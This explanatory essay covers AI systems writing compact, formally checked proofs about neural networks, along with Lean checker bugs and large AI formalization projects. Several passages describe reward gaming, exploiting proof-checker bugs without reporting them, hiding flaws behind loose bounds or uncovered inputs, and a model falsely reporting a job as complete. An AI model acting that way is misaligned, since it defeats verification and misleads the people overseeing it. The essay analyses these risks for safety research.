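Anyone who trains an AI system to write compact proofs needs a single score, but the method produces two numbers, the bound and the length. A simple way to combine them is to subtract a fixed price from the bound each time the length doubles. This table applies three such prices to the average results for Max-of-K with four numbers, counting the empty proof as one operation:

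| Proof | Bound | Operations | Score at 0.1 points per doubling | At 1 point | At 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92 | 2⁴⁷ | 95.2 | 52.9 | −135.1 |
| Cubic | 95.3 | 2²⁵ | 92.8 | 70.3 | −29.7 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2 | 2²¹ | 68.1 | 49.2 | −34.8 |
| Empty | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system scores highest by running the network on every input when the penalty for proof length is small, and by proving nothing when the penalty is large. The cubic proof scores highest when the penalty is between about 0.2 and 3.8 points. No penalty makes the sub-cubic proof score highest, even though it relies on much more of the interpretation, so a system maximizing this score would avoid the proofs that people most want it to find.

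A better rule is to set a maximum length first, as Gross did, and reward the best bound within it. With a limit of about two million operations, the brute-force and cubic proofs are too long, and the empty proof gets no reward.

A length limit doesn't help if the system also chooses the theorem, since it could pick a distribution of easy inputs or a scoring function that gives every network full marks. People have to choose the theorem in advance and code it correctly. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October 2026, OpenAI released about 290 theorems with Lean code, and Buzzard reports that for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. The statement of a compact proof is short, but it refers to a network,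 a distribution and a scoring function, and a mistake in the code for any of these could make the theorem easy to prove and worthless.

### Breaking the checker

An optimizer rewarded for accepted proofs may also find errors in the program that accepts them. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean accepted because of a bug in its kernel. According to skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction three days later, and Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of his report.

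According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the bug let a malicious program get any theorem accepted. It worked even against comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted authors. An independent checker called nanoda didn't have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

Lean's notes for a release six days earlier describe another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol's help. Comparator did protect against that one. The security company Trail of Bits, while using GPT-5.6 to review code, then found a flaw outside the kernel, in a function that cuts pieces out of text. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how it used the flaw to make Lean display a nonsensical few-line proof as correct.

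AI systems helped with all three discoveries, and GPT-5.6 Sol also proved the theorems about attention heads. So a model good enough to write new proofs may also be good enough to break the checker. In these cases people reported the bugs and the developers fixed them, but a system in training would have no reason to report a bug that earned it a high score.

Using several independent checkers makes this kind of cheating harder, and Lean's developers plan to invest in more of them. Accepting only numbers from the AI would avoid the bugs in Lean, because the AI would never submit a Lean proof. But a verifier written in PyTorch is subject to rounding errors, and an optimizer could search for interpretations that exploit them.

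A proof checker can't detect what the proof's author withholds. An AI that was hiding a flaw in a network could return a loose bound, and its operators would have trouble telling this from a real failure to find a tighter one. It could also return a true bound of 95% and leave the flaw among the 5% of inputs that the proof doesn't cover, which only a theorem that allows no exceptions would prevent.

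### How general the author has to be

If finding a reasonably short proof is "understanding-complete", as Gross claims, then an AI that can write these proofs seems unlikely to be narrow. It would need to form hypotheses about an unfamiliar network, test them on the network's weights and notice when they fail. These skills are close to general research ability in machine learning, which is also useful for building more capable AI systems.

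Some parts of a compact proof do not require that ability. Gross told Filan that essentially all of the proof for Max-of-K and for group operations deals with "annoying error terms". He describes proofs about software as longer and more tedious than those in competition mathematics, with many cases to check but less going on in them. In early 2025, he already thought the leading language models were basically good enough to write such proofs. A specialized system might therefore handle the error terms while people, or a more general system, supply the idea.

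Topos Institute's 2024 slides list both parts of this work, formalizing the proofs and automating the interpretation, as open problems. For formalization, the slides point to AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean. For automatic interpretation, they list the next step only as "???".

For very small networks, a narrow system can find the mechanism too. In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, on 62 simple algorithmic tasks. Their method converts a network's internal states into whole numbers or bits, then searches for formulas that connect them and produces a short Python program. It succeeded on 32 of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 30 by writing programs without looking inside a network, but it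 failed 13 of the 32 that the method solved. The method used no language model, so it is about as narrow as an automated interpreter could be. The extracted program is an interpretation of the network, and a compact proof would also have to bound how often the network departs from it.

### How far AI proof-writing has come

AI systems can now write formal proofs that would have taken people years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents running its model Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents directed by Axiom's staff produced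 the Lean version, which has 43.1 million lines, in 24 days.

| Project | System | Starting point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | General-purpose research model from Anthropic | Known proof | 11 days |
| Finite simple groups | AxiomProver, built for proofs in Lean | Known proof, with gaps | 24 days |
| Attention heads | GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model | A question and a list of criteria | 9.5 hours, then 22 minutes for Lean |

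Anthropic describes the model behind the Fermat proof as general-purpose and roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which, so the specialized part was the system around the model.

The finite-groups project is better evidence for specialization. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) identifies the project's system as AxiomProver, which Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* describes as an autonomous group of agents for proving theorems in Lean. AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, a very hard university mathematics contest, by the time the contest ended, and the other 4 in the following days. But a system built to prove theorems can still run on general models, so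 AxiomProver's purpose doesn't show that its abilities are narrow.

These projects don't rule out a narrow prover, but they suggest that the easiest way to have an AI write the proofs today is to put a general model in a restricted environment. Safety then depends on whether the restrictions, including the proof checker, hold, because the model itself can do more than write proofs.

### Formalizing an argument and discovering a mechanism

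In the two largest projects, the agents had a known argument to follow. The Fermat proof follows a published simplification of Andrew Wiles's proof. For finite groups, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues gave the agents a blueprint that draws on 139 papers and books, which they show in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Buzzard has a grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem himself. He says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that Claude's result reveals nothing about mathematics, only what formalization can now do.

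The work involved more than transcription, because Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where the published record needed repair. The most serious was in the argument for a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The project also produced a new result in group theory. According to Huxiu, AxiomProver found a counterexample to a claim in a 1986 paper, and the repair involved working with two experts in the field, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon.

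People have already written out the soundness arguments for the existing compact proofs on paper, as they had the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and these arguments are far shorter. Formalizing the Max-of-K arguments should now be a modest job for an AI system, and it would remove the need to trust that the verifier's code matches the written theorem. But Gross and colleagues never found an argument that would shorten the check of the OV circuit, so an AI would have to find one first.

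AI systems can also find new arguments. Anthropic contrasts the Fermat project with AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol's theorems about attention were also new, although other researchers independently reached one of the main results in a slightly simpler setting. In a separate search, the same model looked for a function that needs more attention heads than a general lower limit suggests. It found an example with 128 input bits in its first seven minutes, and later reduced the number of bits to ten.

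Mathematical ability is unlikely to be the main obstacle to AI-written compact proofs. A theorem about attention heads may have a short proof because it answers a natural question, but a compact proof of a network's behavior has to account for the thousands or billions of particular weights that training produced. If small errors in those weights cancel for no describable reason, as Gross and colleagues suspect they often do, no short proof exists. An AI system could still change the network until it has one, for instance by training away some of the noise, but then it would be editing the system it was supposed to explain, and people would have to decide which edits to allow.

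### Who chooses the theorem and who reads the proof

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* explains that people wrote no mathematics or Lean for the project beyond the one-line statement of the theorem, though they sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement. The agents wrote the statements of the intermediate theorems and checked one another's, which caught several false ones early. This autonomy does little harm there, because the kernel confirms that the intermediate theorems prove the final one, and a tool called comparator confirmed that the final statement matches the version in Lean's main library, so nobody has to read the other 29,510 statements.

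If a compact proof is supposed to explain a network, people have to read its intermediate statements, because they contain the explanation. For Max-of-K, one such statement would be that the matrix of attention scores is nearly rank one. If nobody reads these statements, people still get the bound but learn nothing about how the network works.

Even the author of a proof may need to study it afterward. One step in the Fermat proof depends on work by the mathematician Barry Mazur. About five hours after the agents completed this step, a human reviewer's remark prompted Claude to reread the finished statements and work out which of Mazur's arguments the proof had used. It was the one from his 1977 paper, rather than the 1978 one that Claude thought people usually cite.

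In the AXRP interview, Filan worried that he might read an AI-written compact proof and feel unenlightened. Gross replied that the remaining problem would be translating the mathematics into something a person can hold in mind. He suggested separating the account of the idealized network from that of how closely the real one matches it, and offering proofs of several lengths for readers to choose from. He also mentioned that an automated process might do the translation. That would bring back the problem with neuron labels, because the verifier can confirm the bound but not whether an English summary describes the proof fairly.

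People contributed more to the attention study than the model's nine and a half hours of independent work suggest. The researchers put considerable effort into defining the question, suggested looking for the counterexample, and chose which theorems to keep afterward. In early runs, when given only a goal, the model soon stopped and reported that the job was complete, so the researchers added instructions to keep searching and to try different kinds of argument. In the longer run, the model made 949 tool calls, repeated a wrong explanation before correcting it, and dropped a supposedly new bound because an existing one was stronger. The researchers found such runs hard to steer and their records hard to inspect.

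If people choose the theorem, none of this matters much to whether the result is valid, because Lean checks the finished proof however it was found. It matters more if the system also decides which behaviors of a network to prove theorems about. It could then spend all its effort on harmless properties, even though every proof it returned would be correct.

### Gross and Agrawal's company

In the same interview, Gross announced that he and his coauthor Rajashree Agrawal were founding a start-up to scale up formal verification with AI. As of March 2025, they had not decided whether it would be for-profit. They planned to verify ordinary software rather than neural networks, which fits Gross's preference for proving things about what an AI system produces.

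One early demonstration they had in mind was a tool that would automatically prove that reorganizing a program's code had not changed its behavior. This theorem is easy to state because it is only that two programs do the same thing. Another idea was to translate proofs between the proof assistants Lean and Coq, where one of them has already confirmed that the reasoning is right. More ambitious goals included producing a verified Rust compiler from an existing verified C compiler, and eventually verifying the Linux operating system.

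Gross said a proof about software traditionally takes 10 to 100 times as many lines as the software. For Linux, which has about 30 million lines, that means 300 million to 3 billion lines of proof. Axiom's agents wrote about 1.8 million lines a day. At that rate, the Linux proof would take from about five and a half months to about four and a half years, though proofs about group theory and operating systems may not be equally hard to write per line.

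The company planned to use other developers' models for the reasoning and concentrate on turning a basically correct English explanation into a formal proof. It did not plan to improve the models' reasoning, and Gross said that doing so "wouldn't necessarily be good for safety anyway". Gross expected writing the formal proof to be mostly an engineering problem because, although an almost correct proof is still wrong, a proof assistant's error messages give a model detailed help in fixing it.
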